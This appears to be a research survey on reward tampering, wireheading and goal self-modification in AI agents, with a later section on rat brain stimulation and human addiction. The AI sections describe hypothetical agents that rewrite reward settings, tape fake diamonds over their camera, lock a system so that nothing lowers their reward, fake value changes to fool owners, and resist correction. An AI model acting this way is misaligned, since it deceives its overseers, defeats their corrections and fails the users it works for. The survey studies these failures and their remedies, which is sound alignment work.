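These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decay like this. The agent never loses more than ε in its own discounted utility. But designers often introduce discounting because planning for the distant future is too hard to compute, even though they care about that future themselves, so the theorem gives them a much weaker guarantee than it seems to.

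### When a change of goal serves the old goal

An agent's present values can also give it a good reason to change them. This happens when the agent cares about the modifications themselves, not just their effects, a case that Everitt and colleagues exclude from their model by assumption.

One possibility is a utility function that refers to itself. In his talk, Omohundro gives the example of an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting the function. He considers such a goal obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build it. He also says that an agent with a very large utility function might save storage by deleting parts it never expects to use.

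Following a conditional goal is different from rewriting a goal. Suppose an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When someone proves the conjecture, the agent changes what it does, but its utility function stays the same because it covered both cases from the start.

Other agents provide a more practical reason for an agent to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, ask why an agent whose old values would be better served by adopting new ones doesn't keep the old values and act as the new ones would dictate. They answer that others may react to the values themselves. Such a change usually helps only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function.

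Suppose the owners of the chess program can read its utility function. They fear a program that cares only about winning, so they plan to switch it off, which would leave it with a total of 0. If it adds a term for their welfare, they will let it run, but the new term will distract it and it will win only 20 percent of its games. Adding the term is worth 2 by its original utility function, so a realistic program does it. A promise to behave well wouldn't persuade the owners, since they know the program would have no reason to keep it once the danger had passed. The program would do even better if it could fool them, because it would keep its total of 3. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand hard-to-fake evidence that an agent's values have changed.

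The paper has several more cases of this kind:

- Two agents must agree on how to split $100, or neither gets anything. An agent that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, unless it meets another agent like itself.
- An agent can deter blackmailers by making itself hate giving in to them.
- An agent that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips, so that the enemies will produce green ones to hurt it, and by its original values it gains from every one.

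Visible honesty can also be a disadvantage. An agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid only the fields if it can't tell which it faces. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and it loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, it will be raided every time but keep its castle.

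These bargains appeal most to agents that are doing badly. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a system that became very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would rather adopt new goals that preserve some of its old ones than be completely destroyed. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it has no such need to bargain. But an agent that makes such a bargain is still trying to improve its circumstances, as judged by its current values. The chess program gives its owners a say because it will win more games that way, whereas if it changed its goal to "return 1", its score would no longer depend on winning games.

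A series of such bargains can still destroy the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent that wants paperclips allying with one that wants thumbtacks. To build trust, both change their values to weigh paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Then they meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared values, the additional thumbtacks more than make up for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The agent that started out wanting paperclips now hates them, although it judged each change correctly by the values it had at the time. It could have prevented this with a clause forbidding any later change that its original values would reject, but an ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

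The same paper suggests that under extreme competition, agents might give up almost everything they originally cared about and converge on whichever utility function best helps them survive. Its title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If smarter agents see more reasons to change their goals, intelligence and goals are not independent in every environment.

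### What a stable goal costs

A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to replace u₁, even if u₁ was a mistake, for the same reason that it refuses "return 1". Everitt and colleagues list this first among the drawbacks of their solution. If the chess program's owners decide that it should sometimes let beginners win, the program has a reason to stop the update, because those games are losses by the standard of u₁. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it allows people to correct it, and realistic agents are not corrigible by default.

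Learning what to value can run into the same obstacle. If designers set up this learning as a series of changes to the utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, since each change would make it pursue something other than what it wants now. Everitt and Hutter's agent that treats reward as evidence suggests a way around this, because learning changes its beliefs but not its aim.

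The remaining drawback is that a realistic agent may stop exploring. An agent sometimes has to try moves that look bad to find out whether its model of the world is right, and designers can build in random trial moves for this purpose. But the agent expects these moves to lower its utility, so it may remove them and stay stuck with a wrong model.

### The reward is still open to corruption

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the hedonistic rewrite from wireheading, which in their terminology is not a form of self-modification.

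Miller and colleagues distinguish wireheading from self-modification differently. They describe wireheading as picking a utility function that is easy to satisfy, but their main example is an agent that manipulates an internal meter of its own progress. They argue that this agent hasn't changed its goal, because its goal was always a high number on the meter and the designers were mistaken about it. This explains the meter example well, but it fits the "return 1" program less well, because that program starts with one utility function and ends with another. One could say the program's goal was always a high output from whatever utility function it had, but nobody wrote that goal down, and it is implied only by how the program adds up future utility.

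Everitt and colleagues note in a footnote that Theorem 16 keeps the program from replacing u₁ but not from altering the chess server to send high rewards for lost games. In the original example u₁ is the reward, so if the program could make the server send a 1 after every game, it would expect a total of 10 under its unchanged utility function, compared with 3 for honest play and 0.5 for "return 1". The realistic program would therefore corrupt its reward as soon as it found a way, even though it has no incentive to change its goal.

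Omohundro had described much the same weakness in a chess robot with a register that counts its victories. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, a subprogram can increase the number without playing. His remedy is to define utility over the world, in this case over games won on the board. Designers have to define utility correctly from the start, because a realistic program that already collects its 10 from the server has a strong incentive to resist a better utility function.

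## Rocks and diamonds, or where the line between the two escapes runs

The delusion box changes what an agent observes, and the command "return 1" changes its objective. An agent might also rewrite its reward function, and researchers disagree about whether that would be wireheading or self-modification. The best-known example is in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper on reward tampering, which describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid.

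### An agent that can make rocks pay

The agent's job is to push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. At each step its reward is

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area),

with d = 1 and r = −1. These two settings express what the user wants. But the program that computes the reward runs on a computer somewhere in the agent's world, so the grid has a tile for d and a tile for r. Each time the agent steps on one of them, that setting flips between 1 and −1.

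The paper's grid has one diamond and three rocks. Suppose the goal area has room for all four. An honest agent pushes in the diamond and earns 1 per step from then on. An agent that first steps on the rock tile can push in everything and earn 4 per step. Under the user's original settings, that outcome is worth 1 − 3 = −2.

A more realistic example in the same paper is a program that administers a computer system. While inspecting a suspicious process, it notices a variable in memory that tracks its reward almost perfectly. It finds that changing this variable can raise its reward far beyond the normal range, and then starts encrypting the whole system so that nothing can lower the number again. Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering with the reward function, although the program seems to change the function's output, not the function itself.

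### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues draw *causal influence diagrams* to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for a quantity the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows show what affects what, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to influence only what lies upstream of its rewards. So it may have a reason to tamper with something if a path runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. The rocks-and-diamonds grid has two such paths:

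action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

action → settings d and r → reward

The user wants the agent to earn its reward along the first path only. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up whatever rewards arrive, so it can use both. (It would have no reason to use the second if its reward function already gave full marks to every state.)

Everitt and colleagues count a path as an incentive to tamper only if it reaches a reward without going through another of the agent's decisions. A robot may want to wipe its camera lens, for example, because a clearer picture will help it choose better actions. This path goes through a later decision, so it gives the robot a reason to make the picture more informative but no reason to make it more flattering.

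These diagrams describe what a very capable agent would have reason to do once it understood how its world works. They don't predict what a particular program will learn, because that also depends on the training algorithm, the data and luck.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

The proposed repair removes the second path by having the agent simulate possible futures and score all of them with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this *current reward-function optimisation* and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who designed a theoretical agent that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function.

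Let s₂, s₃ and so on be the layout of the grid at later steps, and θ₂, θ₃ and so on the settings at those steps. At step 1, an ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise

R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + …,

while the repaired agent tries to maximise

R(s₂; θ₁) + R(s₃; θ₁) + ….

The first agent expects 4 per step from flipping the rock tile and pushing everything in. The second expects −2 per step from the same plan because it uses its present settings, which subtract reward for rocks. It expects 1 per step from a plan that doesn't flip the tile, so it leaves the tile alone.

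For this to work, the agent must be able to evaluate its reward function on states it has never visited. That is often feasible, since the function is usually a computer program that designers can give the agent. Planning alone isn't enough, because many planning agents learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. Such an agent might cross the tiles a few times by accident. If its model is good, it would then learn that flipping r raises the reward and start to prefer plans that include it.

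The repaired agent comes in two versions, which correspond to the realistic and the ignorant chess programs. The realistic version foresees that a flipped rock tile would make it push in rocks later. That is bad by its present settings, so it protects them against accidents and vandals, and also against the user. The ignorant version plans as though it will pursue its present settings forever, so it has no reason either to flip the tiles or to avoid them. If the rock tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond, the agent walks over the tile and then starts collecting rocks.

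In the 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues treat this indifference as a defect. In the 2019 paper they also find it useful, because an indifferent agent lets the user correct a bad reward function. But such an agent won't necessarily keep correction possible. In their example, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The agent knows the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function once they exist. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function values every diamond.

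### Fake diamonds

The repair also doesn't stop the agent from feeding the reward function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent and its reward function both receive a view of only nine tiles, the one the agent is on and the ones around it. Two tiles let the agent add a fake diamond or a fake rock to this view, like a small picture taped in front of a camera. The fakes hide whatever is behind them and move with the agent. The plan that earns the most reward is to memorise the way to the goal area, cover the whole view with fake diamonds, and then walk there blind.

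As with the delusion box, scoring futures with the present reward function doesn't prevent this. One might try to extend the repair by making the agent also use the *present* relation between the world and its observations, so that it scores a taped-over future by what the untaped camera would have shown. Everitt and colleagues agree that this would work in principle but think it impractical. A reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, whereas the relation between a real room and a camera image is very complicated and mostly outside the designers' control. They turn instead to Hibbard's proposal of scoring the agent's model of the world.

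So tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs need different fixes, even though both raise the agent's reward while the goal area fills with rocks or stays empty.

### Is the reward function part of the agent?

If the reward function is the agent's own standard of value, flipping the rock tile is self-modification, because the agent now considers rocks good when it used to consider them bad. If the reward function is a measuring device outside the agent, like a bathroom scale, flipping the tile is wireheading, because the agent wanted a high number all along and has rigged the device to get one.

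The sum R(s₂; θ₂) + R(s₃; θ₃) + … describes equally well an agent with a fixed desire for high numbers and an agent that judges each future state by whatever values it will have by then. The two agents do exactly the same thing in the grid, so the mathematics doesn't determine which description is right.

Adding a switch to the grid that fixed the number reaching the agent at 4, whatever the function computed, would distinguish the two agents. The agent that wants high numbers would gain as much from the switch as from flipping the rock tile and moving all the rocks, with less pushing. The agent that judges by its later values would gain nothing, because the switch changes neither the state of the grid nor the function that evaluates it.

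The 2019 paper supports both readings. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as behaviour that changes "the objective to match reality", which sounds like a change of goal. They also cite their 2016 results on self-modification as confirming that agents have an incentive to preserve their reward functions. Yet they say they treat the reward function as external to the agent. A few pages later, they treat the reward function that an agent learns from human feedback as part of the agent.

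Their example of learning from feedback shows how much depends on that choice. This time d and r are each set to 1 or −1 at random, and the agent doesn't know which. It can visit an expert, who reports the true settings, or a fool, who reports 1 for both. With the same one diamond and three rocks, an agent that takes feedback at face value expects 4 per step if it visits the fool. If it visits the expert, it pushes in only what the user wants and expects an average of 2 per step. So it visits the fool, and the user gets an average of 0.

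An agent that seeks approval from a fool who approves of everything may get either a false report or new values, depending on how it treats feedback. If it adopts whatever it infers from feedback as its standard of value, the fool has changed its values. If it treats feedback as evidence about the user's original, fixed wishes, the fool can at most deceive it. Such an agent learns nothing from the approval if it knows the fool approves of everything, so it has no reason to seek it.

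Some agents choose actions by running the reward function on imagined futures, so rewriting the function changes what they will pursue. Others choose actions to get a high reward reading, and rewriting the function is one way to get it.

A third kind of agent has a terminal goal (something it wants for its own sake) that differs from its reward function. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a post on an online forum, points out that training can produce such an agent, so changing a reward function is not the same as changing a terminal goal. Suppose that training on diamonds had produced an agent that wants shiny objects. Flipping the rock tile would increase its reward but wouldn't change its goal or give it shiny objects. If training continued with the new rewards, however, the agent might gradually come to want rocks. Tampering with the function would then be a slow way of changing its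 values.

### Where other authors draw the line

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, draw it very generously. They use "wireheading" for any corruption of an agent's internal structure that brings maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. They list six points at which an agent could do this:

- the reward signal
- the reward function
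- the observation
- the observation function, which turns the state of the world into observations
- the belief
- the rule that updates beliefs

Which of these escapes an agent has reason to use depends on where its reward comes from. If the reward depended directly on the state of the world, the agent would gain nothing from a false observation. If it depends on observations, the agent gains by falsifying a single observation or by altering the function so that every place looks full of gold. If it depends on beliefs, the agent might overwrite its beliefs. Majha and colleagues aren't sure whether a robot that updates its beliefs correctly would have a reason to do that. The 2019 paper on reward tampering concludes, as Hibbard's equations imply, that it wouldn't as long as it plans with its present beliefs.

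Majha and colleagues also tested the first four points in simulation. They started with the *AIXIjs* tile that replaces all later rewards, then added tiles that altered the reward function, the observations or the observation function. The grids were 7 to 20 tiles wide. The agents had limited computing power and sometimes failed to use these tiles, but they used them consistently when their planning horizon was long enough.

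These simulations confirm that a reward-seeker will use any of the four routes. We can't use them to decide whether rewriting the reward function is wireheading or self-modification, because the same agent walks to the same kind of tile every time and only the code behind the tile differs.

Majha and colleagues formally define an agent as vulnerable to wireheading if access to its own parts makes it behave differently from an agent that can affect only the outside world. They acknowledge that this definition could also cover welcome changes, such as an agent improving the way it collects observations.

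In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues begin with the ways an agent's effective goals can change. Some changes happen through ordinary learning, as when a person comes to like mushrooms, or decides that cows are pets and deserve the same protection. Others are deliberate edits that make goals easier to attain, all of which they call wireheading. In "motivation hacking", the agent edits the system that decides what is worth doing. In "representation hacking", it edits its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. An agent that values fluffy bunnies, for example, might simulate some instead of looking after real ones. Motivation hacking is close to what this report calls self-modification, and representation hacking is close to what it calls wireheading.

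Other authors define wireheading much more narrowly. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the term only for tampering directly with the reward signal, and gives separate names to tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. An agent that flips the rock tile is therefore not wireheading under this definition, but it is under the equally narrow one in *Causal Machine Learning*.

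More recent papers still differ on where the line runs. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as interference with how rewards are computed or observed, which covers both cases. By contrast, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) lists a "reward or utility interface" among the five parts of a self-modifying agent, along with its memory and learning algorithm, so rewriting the reward function would be a change to the agent itself.

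| Source | What it calls wireheading | Where rewriting the reward function belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, 2016 | Subverting evidence or reward that comes from the environment | Self-modification, if the function is the agent's utility function |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2019 | Mostly speaks of "reward tampering" instead | One of three kinds of reward tampering, beside tampering with feedback and with inputs |
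| Majha and colleagues | Tampering at any of the six points | Wireheading |
| Herd and colleagues | Deliberate editing of motivations or of representations | Wireheading, as "motivation hacking" |
| *Clarifying wireheading terminology* | Tampering directly with the reward signal | A category of its own |
| *Causal Machine Learning* | Rewriting the reward function's source code | Wireheading |

### The case for a single category

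If authors can't agree on where wireheading ends and self-modification begins, perhaps the distinction should be dropped. In both cases the agent gets a high score without doing the job, and it makes little difference to the user which part of the system the agent interfered with.

The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards makes a more technical case for grouping different failures together. Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward corruption" for four of them: a badly chosen reward, a faulty sensor, a hijacked reward channel, and a misreading of human behaviour. Some remedies help against several of these. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no evidence against a falsely high reward there. If it can also learn about the state from another source, such as a careful human evaluation or stories, it may notice the error,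 whatever caused it.

That is a good reason to group failures of the *signal*, but it doesn't extend to an agent that has replaced its utility function with "return 1". Better information helps an agent recover the true reward from a corrupted report. The self-modified agent may already know the true reward, and more information about it wouldn't change what the agent does.

A commenter under *Clarifying wireheading terminology* also argues for one category, but on the grounds that one solution covers every case. The solution is to build an agent that predicts the consequences of its plans and judges them by its current values. A cleaning robot built this way rejects breaking its camera, rewriting its reward function and interfering with the signal, because each would leave more trash around.

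Another commenter objects that judging plans by the agent's current values prevents tampering only if those values don't favour it. If designers built an agent's values out of a language model such as GPT-3, the agent might well give a high rating to a plan like typing a command that will make it feel amazingly good.

The objection seems right, and the first commenter's later replies more or less concede it by adding that the agent's values must refer to things in its model of the world. So the single solution has two parts. The robot judges by its current values, which keeps it from rewriting them, and those values refer to the world, which keeps it from breaking its camera. Herd and colleagues, who use one word for both escapes, likewise say that the measures against motivation hacking are not enough, because preventing representation hacking also requires goals that a simulation can't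 satisfy.

"Wireheading" can still be a useful umbrella term, but a designer who thinks it refers to a single problem may implement only half of the solution.

### Four designs

The two halves of the solution are separate choices, so there are four possible combinations. One choice is whether an agent's utility is about the signal or about the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* compares this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions to anyone who plugs in. An agent that seeks reward would plug in, while one whose utility is about the world would not. The other choice is whether the agent judges futures by its current utility function or by its later one.

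A robot gathers diamonds on poor ground. Without tampering, it fills a quarter of its goal area, so the true score and its camera's reading are both 0.25 per step. It has two ways to escape. The first is to cover the camera with a picture of a full goal area, which raises the reading to 1. If it still tries to gather diamonds after that, it has to work blind and fills only a tenth of the area. The second is to replace its utility function with "return 1". It then stops working, and the true score and the reading both fall to 0, but the new utility function gives every step a 1.

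We assume that the robot foresees all of this correctly. Each design then assigns the following values per step.

| Utility is about | Futures judged by | Honest work | Covered camera | New utility function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | Current utility | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | Corrupts the signal only |
| The world | Later utility | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | Changes its values only |
| The signal | Later utility | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | May do either |
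| The world | Current utility | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | Does neither |

This table combines results from separate papers that make different assumptions. The distinction between the signal and the world comes from Hibbard's work and from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, whose formal model covers one action by an agent that can't modify itself. The distinction between current and later utility comes from the theorems about the chess program, which concern utility functions defined over an agent's actions and observations. The 2016 paper with those theorems doesn't extend them to utility about the world, but the extension is small, since "return 1" gets the maximum score under later-utility evaluation whatever the old function was about.

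The first two rows show that an agent can take either escape without the other. The robot in the first row covers the camera because it wants a high reading, and it would never give up that desire. The robot in the second row has no interest in false pictures. It will still see accurately that the goal area is empty, but it will no longer mind.

A safeguard against one escape can therefore leave the other open. Suppose designers start with the robot in the third row, which could take either escape. If they make it judge futures by its current utility, it moves to the first row, where it still corrupts its signal. If they instead redefine its utility to be about diamonds in the world, it moves to the second row, where it still changes its values. They need both changes to reach the last row.

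In the third row, both escapes are worth 1 per step, so the robot chooses whichever takes less effort or carries less risk. In the first three rows, as with the house robots, the gain from the best escape grows as the honest score falls. In the last row, the robot gains nothing by escaping, however low its honest score.

The robot in the last row has drawbacks, even though it looks ideal. Its utility function is hard to write, and the robot will resist corrections to it and may still bargain its values away. Herd and colleagues add that predicting the full consequences of every option takes a lot of computation. They think people do this for only some decisions and otherwise rely on quick, learned impressions of what has been rewarding. As a compromise, they suggest an agent could use quick impressions to steer its thoughts and save the full prediction for actions, particularly ones like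 editing its own motivations.

They also describe a case that fits the first row. Someone offers you an implant that keeps you in ecstasy except when you need to eat or look after yourself. If you judge the offer by your present goals, you should refuse, because you would stop pursuing them. But most people have enjoyed new pleasures before and learned to value them, so a future with an easy new source of pleasure may look attractive even by their current values. Judging by current values protects someone from the implant only if those values are about something other than how they will feel.

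The rock tile can go in any of the first three rows, depending on the agent. If an agent wants a high number and sees the reward function as the device that produces it, flipping the tile is equivalent to covering the camera. If an agent uses the function as its standard of value and judges each future by the standard it will have by then, flipping the tile is a change of values. If an agent wants high numbers, uses the function to choose its goals and counts its later satisfaction, flipping the tile is both. An agent that scores the actual positions of the rocks and diamonds with its present settings leaves the tile alone and fetches the diamond.

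## Brain stimulation and drug use

Animals and people can corrupt their reward signals too. A rat with an electrode in the right part of its brain can reward itself without finding food or a mate, and drugs have a similar effect chemically. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, calls drug use a classic example of wireheading in humans, and lists caffeine alongside heroin. But a brain doesn't seem to have a single number as its reward signal, as a robot does. Feeling pleasure, having an urge to get something and judging that it is worth having can occur without one another, which makes it harder to say what a rat or a heroin user has escaped from.

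### Rats that worked for electric current

James Olds and Peter Milner, of McGill University, discovered the effect by accident. They were stimulating rats' brains to study sleep when they noticed that one rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the current. For the experiment in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), they implanted electrodes at various sites in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever sent a weak current to the electrode and had no other effect. Each day the lever worked for three hours and then delivered no current for 30 minutes.

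Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed the lever. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* lists the results by site. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain, pressed the lever in 75 to 92 percent of the intervals when it delivered current and in 6 to 21 percent after the current was turned off. At several other sites, the current made little difference. Two rats with electrodes in a part of the hearing pathway pressed the lever only when the current was off, so they probably disliked it. In a passage quoted in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, Olds and Milner call the control that septal stimulation gave them over a rat's behaviour "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward".

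The famous rates of lever-pressing come from later experiments in which rats stepped on a pedal. Olds (1958) reviews them in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay under the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. Rats with electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger and thirst, often reached about 5,000 presses an hour. The highest rates, at a site in the midbrain, were around 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and carried on at the same rate.

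Olds considered whether the small box was simply producing a compulsion to press, so he reviewed tests in which rats had to travel to the pedal. In a maze, hungry rats running for current averaged over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day and 12 seconds on their first run of the fourth. They had not yet received any current that day, so they must have been heading for something they remembered. In another box, rats had to cross a floor that gave painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats put up with stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for a meal.

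*Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation on bar pressing for food under conditions of deprivation*, by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), describes an experiment in which rats could eat only during a short daily session, when one lever delivered food and another delivered brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation to the point of starvation. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) includes an unpublished story about macaques on an air-force base that refused to let go of the device that gave them brain stimulation. In the story, a mechanic solved the problem with a motor designed to retract aircraft landing gear.

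Yampolskiy overstates the effect of brain stimulation on rats when he writes that it completely displaced their interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to premature death. Olds's rat eventually slept, and the starving rats had to fit all their eating into the same short session as their stimulation. The effect also depends on where the electrode is placed. One rat with a septal electrode pressed for stimulation 1,000 times an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes showed no such satiation.

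Rats do not always seek the strongest current they can get. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows the records of two rats with a choice of levers. Both levers delivered the same burst of stimulation, but one also raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. By switching between them, each rat kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. The rats may still have been seeking as much reward as possible. Olds found that a stronger current reaches cells further from the electrode, and in some places stimulating those cells is punishing, so a moderate current may have been the most rewarding one available.

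People have also controlled their own electrodes. Surgeons implanted one in the thalamus of a 48-year-old woman to treat chronic pain, and the stimulation also caused erotic sensations. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes how she became addicted to it. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to try to get a stronger current. She had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

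The robot that gets full marks in the shower would have no reason to ask anyone to lock the bathroom. Even while using the device, the woman evidently had some other standard by which the stimulation was bad for her.

### Wanting without liking

Olds originally thought the rats pressed the lever because the current felt good, as *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024) recounts. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think lever-pressing is poor evidence of pleasure. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure of having something, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. We usually want what we like, so the difference is easy to miss.

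Researchers judge how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Like a human baby, it licks its lips at sweet tastes and gapes at bitter ones. Many people still associate dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, with pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments in which researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, but when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that when an electrode stimulated the dopamine system, rats became very eager to eat but showed no more liking for the food.

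An animal can even want something that only hurts it. In one experiment, researchers stimulated rats in the amygdala, a region that sends signals to the dopamine system, whenever the rats came near a rod that gave them electric shocks. Normal rats touch such a rod once or twice and then avoid it. The stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained unpleasant.

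People can want a drug without noticing any effect from it. Cocaine users in a laboratory could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

Olds's electrodes may have worked in a similar way. When experimenters switched on the same kind of electrode themselves, rats suddenly began to eat, drink, mate or care for young. Human patients with such electrodes had sudden urges for sex or something to drink. Berridge concludes that the electrodes certainly produced wanting but may not have produced much pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), an early study of two patients, also found that people will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. But pleasure surely played some part for the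 woman with the thalamic electrode, who reported erotic sensations.

The comparison with wireheading depends on whether the current causes pleasure or only wanting. If it causes pleasure, the rat resembles the robot in the shower. If it causes only wanting, the rat doesn't get a high score, and it resembles a robot with a fault that keeps sending it back to the shower even though the reading there is still 0.2. In a simple learning program, one number both measures success and makes the program repeat whatever came before it. The rats show that different systems in a brain can perform these two functions. A rate of 5,000 presses an hour is strong evidence that a rat wants the current, but it doesn't measure how good the rat's situation is by the rat's own standards.

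Critics question whether the theory covers all drugs. Most of the original evidence came from stimulants such as cocaine, and they argue that heroin works differently. In two brain-imaging studies of people with long histories of heroin use, opioids caused no measurable rise in dopamine, even though heroin gave them a euphoric high. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the researchers scanned these people only 24 hours after their last dose of methadone, when tolerance can hide the effect. They add that the method is insensitive, since the 8 to 9 percent change that morphine produced in another study may reflect roughly a fivefold increase in dopamine. They concede that the human evidence is scant and partly contradictory. If the critics are right, heroin may fit the old picture of a drug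 taken for pleasure and relief better than the electrodes do.

### Do bad circumstances drive drug use?

An agent that counts the score it will have after escaping its objective gains more from escaping the worse things are going. If drug use follows the same pattern, we would expect people and animals to use more drugs in bad circumstances and fewer when their circumstances improve.

The best-known evidence comes from the Vietnam War, where US soldiers could easily get cheap, very pure heroin. Lee Robins, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, led a study of about 900 Army enlisted men who came home in September 1971. The group combined a random sample of returning soldiers with men who had tested positive for drugs on leaving Vietnam. Her team interviewed them 8 to 12 months after their return and asked for urine samples to check their answers.

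About 34 percent of the soldiers had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 percent had become addicted. In their first year home, around 10 percent of the soldiers tried heroin, but only about 1 percent became addicted again. Later interviews showed that about 12 percent of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within their first three years home.

These men had left a war, but they had also left a place where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to find. Robins found that those who saw more combat weren't more likely to use heroin, once she took their history before the war into account. That is hard to explain if misery was the main cause. The change of place may also have mattered because the veterans left behind most of their cues for using heroin. Robinson and Berridge argue that surroundings and other cues trigger much of the craving for a drug. They mention flight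 attendants who smoke but typically feel no craving on a long flight until shortly before landing, when they will soon be able to have a cigarette.

Experiments on rats can separate some of these factors. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University built "Rat Park", a large enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage, where rats of both sexes lived together. They gave these rats and rats living alone in small cages a choice between plain water and sweetened water containing morphine. The caged rats drank far more morphine. In one comparison, caged males drank about 19 times as much as males in the park.

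In a second experiment, published in 1981, Alexander and colleagues moved some of the rats from one kind of housing to the other before the test. Where a rat lived during the test mattered more than where it had grown up. They explained this by proposing that morphine interferes with the complicated things rats do in a colony. On this account, rats in the park avoided the drug because they preferred those activities, which differs slightly from saying that caged rats took it to relieve their misery.

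Attempts to repeat Rat Park had mixed results. In a 1996 paper, Bruce Petrie reported that housing made no clear difference to how much morphine his rats drank, and suggested that genetic differences between the rats might explain the conflict with the earlier work. *From concepts to treatment*, a published dialogue between a laboratory researcher and a clinician, acknowledges "some biases" in the original experiment, but the laboratory researcher points out that many better-controlled studies have since supported the general finding. When rats can choose another reward, such as sweet water, food or company, they take less cocaine, heroin, alcohol, nicotine or methamphetamine, and sometimes stop altogether.

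In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a second rat. Given a choice, the rats almost always chose company. This was true of males and females, at different drug doses, of rats that scored high on a test of addiction-like behaviour, and whether the rats lived alone or with others between sessions. But the preference weakened when the researchers delayed the company or made the rats accept a foot-shock to get it.

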